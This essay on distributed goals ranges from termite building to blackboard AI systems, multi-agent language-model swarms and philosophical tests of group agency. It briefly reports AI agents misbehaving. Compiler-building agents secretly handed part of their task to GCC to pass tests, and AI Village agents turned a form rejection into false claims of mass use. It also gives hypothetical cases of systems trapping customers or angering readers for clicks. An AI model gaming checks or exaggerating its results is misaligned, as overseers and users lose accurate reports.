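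Moisture can also account for building that looks purposeful. African *Macrotermes* termites extend their mounds mostly on still nights in the rainy season. In *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot*, Carey, Bardunias and colleagues (2021) programmed a single robot to carry a block towards the mouth of a short tunnel and, when the humidity dropped below 75%, put it down against a wall or an earlier block. The robot dripped water as it moved, much as termites bring wet soil. In still air the damp zone spread outwards and the robot lengthened the tunnel. When a fan blew across the mouth, or when the water tank was empty, it closed the tunnel off. The robot had no instruction about wind or about closing anything, though an observer might conclude that it wanted to keep out the wind. People handed it the blocks and moved the tunnel's roof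 forward by hand, so the trials show that the rule is sufficient to produce this pattern, but not that termites use it.

I think the idea of stigmergy mostly still applies without its most famous chemical, though "trace" now has to cover more. Carey and colleagues distinguish stigmergy, in which earlier deposits guide building, from building guided by a template, an existing feature of the surroundings such as a humidity boundary. Facchini's termites began with a template, since the researchers had made the pillars. But each pellet makes the surface rougher, which can only strengthen the evaporation there, so the template soon includes the termites' own work without any need for an added signal.

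### What the traces store

Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a colony as recording its activity in its environment and using that record to organise what it does next. A scent trail records roughly how many ants have passed recently, and a comb records where the walls are. Neither contains the outcome that an observer would name as the colony's goal. On a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other, the pheromone shows which branch the ants have been using but not whether it is the shorter one, because a colony trapped on the long branch leaves the same kind of trail as one that has found the short branch.

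*Revisiting absent trails* (2026), a paper on termite memory, notes that ants learn routes and landmarks and that this learning changes how they follow trails. An ant may well represent the food it is walking towards. If many do, reaching the food is a copied goal. Once a trail is strong, using that branch comes close to a recorded goal, because the trail marks the branch and guides ants along it. Only the preference for the shorter branch is not represented in any ant or mark.

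That preference is a poor distributed goal, however, because it depends too much on which branch has the first trail: 16 of 18 colonies that began with a trail on the long branch kept using it. Faster evaporation would make it easier for a colony to switch, because old trails would fade, and Dorigo and colleagues report that route-finding software modelled on ants performs badly without evaporation. But a trail that fades too quickly disappears before the next ant arrives, as the pheromone does when too few termites are building.

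The round comb is a better example of a goal that no component represents, since its shape need not be stored in any wasp or wall. If someone cut a cell out of the rim, the gap would have several walls around it, so the next wasp should be especially likely to build there. The rule would then restore the outline without any wasp detecting that the comb was no longer round. This is inferred from the building probabilities; Theraulaz and Bonabeau did not test it. It also applies only to damage that leaves the usual cues in place. When Smith's mud wasp encountered a hole that looked like a new nest entrance, it built a second funnel.

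## How do AI components coordinate through a shared workspace?

Termites and wasps coordinate through what they build, and engineers have made programs coordinate in a similar way since the 1970s. In a blackboard architecture, specialised modules read and write partial results on a shared data structure, the blackboard, instead of calling one another directly. The designers of such a system can explain what each part is for, so its goal should be easier to locate than an insect colony's.

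### From sound to sentence in Hearsay-II

The design comes from Hearsay-II, a program that a team at Carnegie-Mellon University developed between 1973 and 1976 to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains that this was difficult because people vary in how they speak, rooms are noisy, and a program's theories of speech are incomplete. If a word could be either "till" or "tell", every phrase that might contain it is also uncertain.

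Hearsay-II's blackboard had several levels, from short segments of sound through syllables, words and word sequences up to phrases. Each entry was a hypothesis with a credibility rating from 0 to 100. One hypothesis might be that the word "by" occurred between 0.52 and 0.72 seconds. The modules, called knowledge sources, each had a condition and an action that it triggered. When a new syllable appeared, one module posted words containing it. These words could then meet the conditions of other modules. No module needed information about which other module had written an entry or which would use it.

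Many actions were usually waiting at once, so a scheduler calculated a priority for each and ran the one with the highest. An action's priority depended on how credible the entries that triggered it were, what it would probably add, and how good the existing hypotheses were for the stretch of sound it dealt with.

Erman and colleagues trace the 2.25-second spoken question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through 39 steps. The first modules cut the sound into segments, grouped these into rough syllables and looked up matching words. They put 90 words on the board, but only four were right: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another module joined neighbouring words that could follow each other in the grammar. It posted four fragments: "are" at the start of the question, "and Feldman" at the end, and two wrong ones, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin".

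The system then tried to extend the fragments. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound ruled out 277. Of the remaining 15, the surname "Reddy" had the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", got 65. The scheduler set "are Reddy" aside for the moment and turned to the end of the question, where "Feigenbaum" fitted well before "and Feldman". Working backwards, the system added "by" and then "any". The module that attached "any" found the same word at the end of another fragment, "are any", and joined the two into a complete question.

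That was step 25. A module named STOP then discarded several dozen competing hypotheses that were unlikely to do better. The system spent about ten steps on the remaining alternatives, including "are Reddy cited by". None improved on the complete question, so STOP accepted it. A final module turned the question into a database query for articles by the two authors.

In a test on 23 new questions from one speaker, Hearsay-II produced the wrong query for 9% and got at least one word wrong in 19%. HARPY, a rival program from the same university, produced the wrong query 5% of the time on the same task and needed less computing. HARPY's designers compiled all the sentences the grammar allowed into a single network of sounds, without using a blackboard. Erman and colleagues attributed HARPY's better results partly to more debugging and tuning, and expected the blackboard to be more useful for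 problems that need more varied kinds of knowledge.

### Where Hearsay-II's goal lies

Most of Hearsay-II's modules don't represent a correct interpretation of the whole question. The syllable module, for instance, posts syllables whatever the question turns out to be. Yet the system as a whole is persistent. Two of the four fragments in the example were correct, and either could have led to the right answer. Erman and colleagues report cases in which errors blocked the path from one correct fragment and the system reached the right sentence from another. If the search stalls, a control module lets the word-finding module post more candidates. William James's standard is whether something finds another route to the same end when blocked, and by that standard the system is closer to Romeo than to the iron filings.

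I think the goal lies mainly in two components, STOP and the scheduler, rather than being distributed across the system. STOP looks for a phrase that spans the whole question and has a high enough rating, then uses the best such phrase to discard others. The scheduler's formula estimates how much each action will help in recognising the question. When the researchers ran every triggered action in each round, without any ordering, the error rate rose from 29% to 48% of sentences and the processing time more than doubled. The scheduler evidently mattered a great deal, though the system still got about half the sentences right without it.

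No component of Hearsay-II specifies the route the search takes, which here starts from "Feldman" and works backwards. A trivial change to one control module, so that it requests initial words only at the beginning of the question, makes the whole system work from left to right. This changes the order of the search but not the condition for finishing.

### Why designers wrote goals on the board

Hearsay-II's scheduler rated actions only by their immediate effects. If a module couldn't run because information was missing, the system didn't record what was missing. It relied on important information turning up eventually.

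In *Unifying Data-Directed and Goal-Directed Control*, Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka (1982) added a second blackboard for goals. They observed that each module already had the implicit goal of producing its kind of output, and they made these goals explicit. Each entry on the new blackboard was a request for a certain kind of hypothesis in a certain area of the original one.

Their system tracked vehicles using the signals the vehicles gave off. Suppose the system gives one signal low priority because it is weak, then builds a credible track from stronger signals elsewhere. It posts the goal of extending this track, works out where the next signal should be, and finds the weak one there, so it raises that signal's priority. The system could instead have posted the expected signal on the ordinary blackboard, but other modules might then have mistaken it for real data.

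Corkill and colleagues tested this on a vehicle whose signals were strong at both ends of its path and weak in the middle, with a false "ghost" track of medium strength nearby. The system needed 54 module runs to construct the correct track without subgoals and 28 with them, mainly because it made fewer attempts to join pieces of the real track to pieces of the ghost. It reached the correct track either way, so the written goals weren't necessary for that, but they saved it from work that looked promising only locally. This was a single simulated scenario, so the saving may not be typical.

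BB1, Barbara Hayes-Roth's blackboard system from Stanford, treated choosing its next action as a separate problem with its own blackboard. Control modules wrote strategies and priorities on this second blackboard, and the scheduler rated every waiting action against those currently posted. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, describe its use in PROTEAN, a program that models the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

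At one point, the action that best fitted PROTEAN's plan was to adjust the positions of two helices relative to each other. It couldn't do this because it hadn't yet fixed the position of one of them, Helix 3, relative to a reference helix. A control module detected the obstacle and wrote a new goal on the control board, to fix Helix 3's position. This raised the rating of an action that would achieve the goal, and the scheduler ran that action. Another control module then deactivated the goal, and a few cycles later PROTEAN adjusted the two helices as planned.

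This resembles the version of the chess program that Cummins found boring, in which the running program constructs a goal that no line of code mentions. PROTEAN's code contains only a general rule for removing obstacles, and the goal about Helix 3 is recorded on its control board at a certain point while the system runs. Changing that record would change what the system does next. Corkill and colleagues point out that people can also put a high-level goal on the board to steer the system towards a particular kind of solution. Johnson and Hayes-Roth add that BB1 systems rely on their control plans to explain their actions. They demonstrate that BB1 can combine several ways of planning, but don't measure how much this improves PROTEAN's results.

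### Sixteen agents, one repository

Teams of language models now use code repositories, forums and shared documents much as Hearsay-II used its blackboard. But a module in Hearsay-II could do only one narrow job, so the overall goal had to be in the control components or on the board. A language model can take in the whole assignment, and designers usually give it to every agent, so the agents need the workspace mostly to divide the work.

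In the compiler project, for example, Carlini prompted every agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. An agent claimed a task by creating a file with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt", and deleted the file when it had finished. Most of the time, agents took the next most obvious problem, so no one needed to plan who would do what. Carlini did give some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation.

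He put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. For just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those compiled by GCC, the established compiler, with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

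One shortcut suggests how much the agents' surroundings mattered. Carlini wanted a compiler that depended on no other compiler. On one type of processor, part of Linux's start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took up more than 60. Their compiler therefore hands this part to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating. The prompt gave every agent a copy of the goal, but the tests in the repository also recorded what would count as success, and the two versions didn't quite agree. In this case, a working Linux seems to have taken priority over independence from other compilers.

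### Game-building swarms and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that built text-based fantasy games for web browsers. Each swarm had 12 hours to create a game. Every agent had its own virtual computer, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried five of its Claude models and three prompts. In the basic prompt, it told agents to form teams and work together. In another, it specified the types of team, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the third, it named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

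All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were baffling. But the models differed greatly in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. One was the share of proposed code changes that the swarm merged into the main version of the game. The other was code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, with more weight on files of which the agent had written a larger share. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that worked only on files it wrote alone would score zero.

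| Model | Changes merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large swarms | agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | most | very little, because agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | most | more than the other newer models, though still low |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 swarm proposed 980. Both ran into conflicts and left most of their changes unfinished. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only the Sonnet 5 swarm merged most of its changes while working on shared files.

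Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it named a chief executive. If the arrangement of the agents had determined what the swarm pursued, putting one agent in charge should have had more effect and replacing the model less. The result fits the explanation that each agent held its own copy of the goal, since every agent already knew it was supposed to help make a game. It isn't conclusive, because the forum and the repository stayed the same under all three prompts, and the agent named chief executive may not have directed the others much.

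Copies of a model can also appear to coordinate because they behave alike. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Their identical model and instructions are enough to explain the shared name.

A shared forum seems to have been more useful for finding security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. Using Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 in 6.5 million, or about a third as many per token. But Anthropic had limited the separate agents to the projects' core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core code.

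*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison, which divides a group's performance by the best a single agent could achieve with the same total budget and credits collaboration only if the ratio is above 1. The bug hunt doesn't provide this ratio because the budgets and search areas differed. It does show that the forum affected where the agents looked, since the two methods had only 12 flaws in common. It also shows that agents in the swarm specialised and built their own tools, though every agent's prompt still contained the goal of finding flaws.

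### Records that guide and records that don't

Writing something in a shared workspace doesn't make it a goal of the system. AI Village, a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest, gives agents from several companies a common goal, a group chat, documents and individual memory files. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents write onboarding guides without pointing newcomers to them, and lists of lessons that later agents have to learn again. They can search the project's history but mostly don't.

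Other records in the Village have influenced the agents too much. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and recorded in memory that all future messages should mention the reply. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

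The difference probably comes from how the records reach the agents. Each agent's prompt automatically includes its memory file, current goal and recent chat, but an agent has to decide to open a document. Someone looking for recorded goals would therefore need to know which records the components read, as well as what they contain. In BB1 it was easy to tell which records were read, because the scheduler consulted the control board on every cycle.

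### Outcomes that nobody wrote down

In each of these systems, at least one component or record contained the main goal, because people built the system for a particular job and wrote that job down. These cases therefore can't show how often distributed goals arise by accident. Evidence of that would have to come from outcomes that nobody asked for, and there are two possible examples.

In one case, the Village agents were discussing how to use a tool for asking humans to do tasks in the physical world. One agent suggested an artwork visible from space, and another scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had expanded the hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the earlier ones, but no agent had set out to design the whole project. Kozobarich compares this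 with an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, in which agents expanded a constitution from 200 words to nearly 10,000.

This kind of growth is not a goal, because it does not settle at any particular size. The imaginary writing system settled at twelve pages because its two reviewers pushed the length in opposite directions, whereas the Village agents only added material.

The other example is the way Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents kept to their own files. The basic prompt asked for teamwork, but nobody told the agents to divide up the game, and doing so kept conflicts down. This might be a distributed goal, or each agent might prefer to work on code it wrote. Anthropic didn't test which. One could reassign half of the files partway through a run and see whether the swarm returned to having one main author per file. If it did, the next step would be to give a single agent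 a repository full of someone else's code, with no other agents around, and see whether it still avoided the existing files. If it did, the pattern in the swarm would come from a habit that each of the 80 agents already had, rather than from a distributed goal.

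## Is a system-level goal real, or only a way of describing the system?

Suppose tests on one of the game-building swarms showed that keeping to one's own files was not just a habit of the individual agents. Some philosophers would still deny that the swarm had a goal, because each edit can be explained by what one agent read and did. Others would doubt that a goal requires anything more than the tests had shown. This dispute is older than language models and mostly concerns companies, courts and states, but its arguments also apply to AI systems.

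### A pipeline that keeps its customers

Suppose a streaming company handles cancellation requests through an AI pipeline. One specialist model closes the account at once, another first checks for a technical fault, and a third offers to pause the payments. A router, an ordinary program, sends most requests to whichever specialist has earned the most good ratings per request. The ratings come from a form that another program emails to the customer's account a week later.

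Customers who have left no longer have an account, so they never rate the specialist that handled their request. The specialist that closes accounts at once therefore gets no ratings, and the router stops using it. The managers notice that few people succeed in leaving, so they add a new specialist that closes accounts even faster. Within weeks the router drops that one too. Every manager and every model, if asked, would answer that customers should be free to go, and no prompt or file mentions keeping them. The pipeline still retains customers whatever mix of specialists it starts with, as long as at least one specialist is slow.

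### Realism about group agents

Realists hold that an organised group can have goals as literally as its members do. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this from scientific practice. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as a single profit-maximising agent, and some theories of international relations treat a state as a single strategic player. If we can't explain what a group does without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has them, just as physics gives us a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Disagreement among the members doesn't count against the group having goals. But joint effort alone doesn't make a group an agent. Workers on strike, for example, remain individual agents who happen to want the same thing. Carlini's sixteen compiler-writing agents, each with a copy of one prompt, look more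 like the strikers than like a firm.

List and Pettit use their voting theorem to argue that a group's goals are not just its members' goals added up. The members' attitudes, taken all together, may fix the group's attitudes, but their attitudes to a single proposition generally don't fix the group's attitude to it. Polling the members about a goal therefore doesn't show whether the group is pursuing it.

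So far this seems to favour a real goal in the streaming pipeline. But List also requires an agent to have states that encode how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Being easy to interpret as an agent is good evidence of meeting these conditions, but it isn't the same as meeting them.

A board of directors can meet the conditions for group agency without any director sharing the board's goal. The board votes on the reasons for a policy one at a time and records the resulting policy in its minutes, and the staff carry it out. Every member may disown the policy's goal, but anyone can read it in the minutes. The pipeline's table of ratings gives a distorted picture of how satisfied customers are, but nothing in the pipeline represents keeping customers as a goal, unless the whole arrangement of router and survey counts as representing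 it. The theorem does not explain the pipeline's behaviour either, because the pipeline never combines its models' judgments. The best-known defence of group agency therefore gives clearer support to recorded goals that no member shares than to goals distributed across a system's parts.

One could also treat the question as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning and learning. A sponge larva that swims towards light has low levels of these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner. They allow that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The pipeline would rank near the vacuum cleaner or below it, because it adjusts to feedback but makes no plans.

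### Real patterns

Dennett's condition for agency is weaker than List's. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever they make sensible. If this works well and often enough, Dennett counts the thing as an agent, whatever it contains.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses the concern that goals exist only for an observer by giving a criterion for when a pattern is real. On this criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett illustrates this with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. One program drew the same five black bars in all of them and then added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A fairly clean picture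 takes far fewer, because one can send the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. As the noise increases, the list gets longer, until in the worst picture the rule saves nothing.

He then moves to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. These are the only rules, but some large patterns of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess. Such a pattern might need ten trillion cells, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres across.

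To predict the next move of Dennett's chess computer, which is built in the Game of Life, someone could apply the game's rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or they could work out White's best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett adds that the rules of thought we find this way needn't be written down inside the thinker, any more than a bird's wing contains a statement of aerodynamics. This leaves room for a goal that belongs to the whole system without being represented in any one component.

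A manager at the streaming company who assumes that the pipeline is trying to keep customers can predict, without looking at any ratings, that the router will stop using the next fast specialist. The goal is real by Dennett's criterion because assuming it gives the same answer as replaying every rating, with far less work.

But we can describe the system almost as briefly by saying that only customers who stay get to rate anyone. This description also predicts that the router will drop the fast specialist. It predicts that the pipeline will do nothing about customers who cancel through their bank, and that it would let people leave if former customers were emailed the rating form. A system that wanted to keep its customers, and had the means, would resist both the bank cancellations and the change to who gets the form.

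Dennett expected rival descriptions like these. He imagines two people betting on the next dot, one using a simple pattern that often fails and the other a complicated pattern that seldom does. Both may get rich, and he sees no need to call either of them wrong. That is fair while both descriptions predict well enough. But once someone changes the survey's mailing list, the two descriptions of the pipeline make different predictions, and the one that mentions a goal is wrong. The goal is therefore a real pattern only while the survey stays unchanged.

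### What is left for the group to do?

Deflationists think that talk of group goals is shorthand for facts about members. The philosopher Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, asks what a group's mental state would explain. Suppose that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires Sally. Each member of the hiring committee voted for her, someone sent the letter, and someone arranged her pay. Once we have listed these people's thoughts and actions and the documents they passed around, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself explains nothing more. The sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true, just as it can be true that the average American family has 3.14 members even though no family does.

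Rupert treats animal groups the same way. If one site holds 80% of the food and another 20%, a population of animals tends to split in about those proportions. This looks like a group solving a problem, but a single great tit already divides its visits this way, so the visits of a hundred add up to the same split. The Argentine ants are a harder case for him because no ant compares the two branches, so there are no individual preferences to add up. Rupert could still explain the colony's choice in terms of the ants and their trail, since he allows explanations to include physical things that individuals produce.

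Critics have objected that this reasoning would also rule out individual minds, because in principle neurons explain everything a person does. Rupert replies that people have first-hand evidence that they think. He adds that thoughts and neurons belong to different sciences, so a pattern that is simple in psychology may look disordered when described in terms of neurons. A group's thoughts, by contrast, would be the same kind of thing as its members' thoughts and would merely duplicate them.

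Both replies are weaker for AI systems. Nobody has first-hand evidence of what a language model wants, so we infer its goals from the outside, as we do the pipeline's. And the pipeline's tendency comes from a router, a table and a mailing program, which have no thoughts that a system-level goal could duplicate. Explaining the tendency in terms of these parts requires the same sort of hodgepodge that Rupert thinks justifies using psychology to explain a person.

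He would probably still deny the pipeline a mental state, because he finds nothing in typical groups that resembles the representations cognitive science posits in individuals. But he says he hasn't tried to show that groups lack other kinds of causally effective states, and he accepts that future evidence could even show that groups have minds. His argument therefore doesn't rule out distributed goals.

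Kirk Ludwig's *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and its sequel about institutions use the grammar of sentences about action to defend a deflationary view, on which group action involves no agent beyond the individual people. "We moved the piano" can mean that each of us moved it separately, or that we each contributed to moving it once. Neither reading refers to a further agent. When a company signs a contract, a person signs it, and the signature counts as the company's because people have accepted that role for the signer. A group does something together intentionally only if each member intends to play a part in a shared plan. Nobody at the streaming company has a plan for trapping customers. On Ludwig's analysis, the staff may therefore trap customers jointly but unintentionally, much as people crossing a field wear a path into it.

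In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit answer the objection that the group level causes nothing by comparing it to boiling water that cracks a closed flask. A particular molecule struck the glass at the decisive moment, but the boiling also explains the crack, because if that molecule had missed, another would have done the same. Similarly, the managers could replace every specialist in the pipeline with another of the same type, and customers would still find it hard to leave. A list of which model handled which request leaves that out. Boiling isn't an intention, so the comparison establishes a cause at the level of the system but not a mind, though customers who want to cancel face much the same difficulty either way.

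### Working out a ship's position

People often call a system's goal distributed when only its work is distributed. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes an example from navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Near land, the crew fixed the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on either side of the ship viewed landmarks through telescopic sights and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and another drew each one as a line on the chart. The ship was where three of these lines roughly met. No sailor did the whole computation, and the ones taking bearings didn't need to see the chart. But the crew all knew what the work was for, so each of them held a copy of the goal.

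Even the method can be unplanned. Once, the ship lost power as it entered harbour, and its main compass failed. Without it, the team had to add several numbers to work out each bearing. Over dozens of bearings, and after much confusion, two of the sailors fell into an efficient way of splitting the addition between them. Hutchins concluded that the team had found this solution before any of its members had. Throughout, everyone was trying to work out the ship's position.

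The swarms whose agents kept to their own files may have been like this crew, in that every agent already had the goal and only the method was unplanned. In the streaming pipeline, by contrast, the company designed the division of labour but nobody intended the goal it served.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does would settle the argument. *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002) recommends it as a better starting point than the good intentions people like to attribute to a system. The maxim is a useful corrective in the case of the streaming company, whose managers could sincerely keep saying that customers are free to leave.

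Taken literally, Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does makes every side effect a purpose and means that no system ever fails. Scott Alexander objected on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the purpose of a cancer hospital would then be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that of the New York buses to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The problem also has a formal version, in which one can always write down some goal that a given behaviour achieves perfectly. Beer was aware that observers choose which purpose to attribute to a system. When his car needed parts, he reckoned that the manufacturer's supply system might serve to minimise the money tied up in stock, while to him as a customer it was a system for not supplying parts.

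The maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID) needs a limit. An effect should count as a purpose only if the system would keep producing it when conditions change. If the city closed a street, the buses would take another. But if it bought electric buses, emissions would fall and nobody would try to raise them again, and a hospital with a better drug would cure more than two-thirds of its patients, so neither the emissions nor the two-thirds cure rate is a purpose. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a reader defends Beer along these lines, pointing to systems that adapt to resistance and continue towards an end that nobody intended. Alexander accepts that talk of purpose makes sense for a system that nobody designed and that has no people in it, but otherwise prefers to keep the word for what a system is trying to do. He adds that knowing a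 system's purpose can help predict its behaviour even when it fails. Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, but its actions are still easier to predict if one assumes that it is trying to.

### What an auditor can use

An auditor who takes realism seriously will read the records the system acts on as well as question its components. Each model could accurately report that it didn't aim at the outcome, while the records may contain a written policy that no component holds. The auditor will also ask who is responsible for the whole system. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap. He would have regulators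 require that an autonomous AI system in a high-stakes setting either be able to act as a moral agent or have someone else take on its liability. A company then couldn't excuse itself by showing that each of its models had passed its tests.

The auditor can take a procedure from Dennett. Before changing the system, they can write down what the supposed goal predicts and what the best account of the parts predicts, then make the change and compare how accurate each prediction was and how much work it took. The change should be one that nobody used to infer the goal. Adding another fast specialist to the pipeline would teach the auditor little, but changing who receives the rating form would distinguish between the two accounts.

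Rupert's insistence on explaining a system by its parts is most useful for repairs. An auditor who reported only that the pipeline has the goal of keeping its customers might recommend better models or a firmer prompt, neither of which would help. If the auditor traced the ratings back to the mailing list, they would tell the company to send the form to former customers too.

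## How can one test whether a group of components acts as a single agent?

Turning Dennett's comparison of predictions into a formal test requires specifying what a goal predicts and which changes to make. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) specifies both for groups, building on earlier work about single agents.

### A mouse, a rock and a thermostat

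*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A mouse that starts in the middle of three squares heads right if the cheese is usually there. If experimenters start putting the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it heads left. If they make the floor so icy that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, it should learn to set off away from the cheese.

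Adapting in this way takes more than persistence. A thermostat will reheat a room after someone opens a window, but if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and make a cold room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, though the thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently to control a cooler. A composite system can likewise be goal-directed without being an agent in this stricter sense.

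### Two models of one system

A causal model lists variables and gives a rule for working out each one from its direct causes and an element of chance. An intervention, such as moving the cheese, overrides one of these rules. Jørgensen and colleagues use models in which the rules are variables too, so one rule can depend on another. For example, the mouse's rule for choosing a direction depends on the rule for placing the cheese.

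They define an agent relative to a utility function. A component is an agent for a given utility function if, whatever rules the rest of the system follows, its own rule achieves the highest expected utility available to it. It is a non-trivial agent if its behaviour also differs between at least two of those situations, which the rock's does not.

For a group, one writes down two models. The detailed model contains every component, and the simple one has a single agent in place of the group. Two translations connect them. The first, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones, and the second, ω, turns interventions on the detailed system into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

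P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. One can intervene on the real components and then summarise the result, or summarise the intervention first and work out what a single agent would do. If the two always agree, the group acts as that agent. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, someone could carry out every intervention in the simple model on the detailed system.

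The result of the test depends heavily on which interventions ω covers, and Jørgensen and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the test. In the streaming company's cancellation pipeline, for example, customers who stay might rate all the specialists about equally well. If the interventions only change how many customers each specialist keeps, the router will then behave much like an agent that wants to keep customers, since it moves to whichever specialist now keeps the most. If the interventions also include sending the rating form to former customers, the router's behavior will no longer match that agent's.

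### The actor and the critic

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a common design splits the learner into a critic, which predicts the reward for each possible action, and an actor, which takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward, while the actor aims to maximise the prediction. Together they seem to aim at the reward itself, although neither does so alone.

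This causes trouble for anyone trying to work out a system's incentives from a diagram. If one draws the critic as the only agent, which looks reasonable, the standard analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world or the reward, and this is clearly wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2023) credit this puzzle to a private exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Their own method identifies two agents. They also drew a coarser diagram with one agent that maximises reward and called it accurate, but they didn't show why it was allowed.

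Jørgensen and colleagues give the missing argument for a case with two actions and two states of the world. Suppose a news site shows each reader either a gardening article or a political one. The reader ends up calm or angry, then either clicks on another article or leaves. A click is the reward. The gardening article angers 20% of readers and the political one 70%.

| | Critic's prediction for gardening | Critic's prediction for politics | Actor's choice |
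|---|---|---|---|
| Angry readers click 90% of the time, calm ones 10% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 | politics |
| Angry readers click 10% of the time, calm ones 90% | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34 | gardening |

The pair makes readers angry when anger brings clicks and stops when it doesn't. A single agent that simply wanted clicks would make the same choice as the pair in both rows. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in the table, and that the abstraction is strong, so the simple model can leave out the critic.

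Neither the actor nor the critic would do this alone. The critic doesn't choose articles. If someone froze its predictions before readers changed their habits, the actor would keep choosing politics and get clicks from 34% of readers instead of 74%.

The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exact. A critic that is still learning will lag behind its readers. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe where a system settles rather than how it gets there.

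The actor and critic together are a collective agent, but clicks are a distributed goal only in a weak sense, because one of the components represents them. The critic predicts real clicks, and its predictions guide the choice of article. The division of labour is unusual because the actor brings about clicks using only the numbers from a critic that isn't itself trying to produce them.

### Two components with the same goal

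Components that share a goal can still fail this test, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each agent receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents can also get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed two-agent model therefore allows an outcome that the simpler single-agent model rules out, so the abstraction is invalid.

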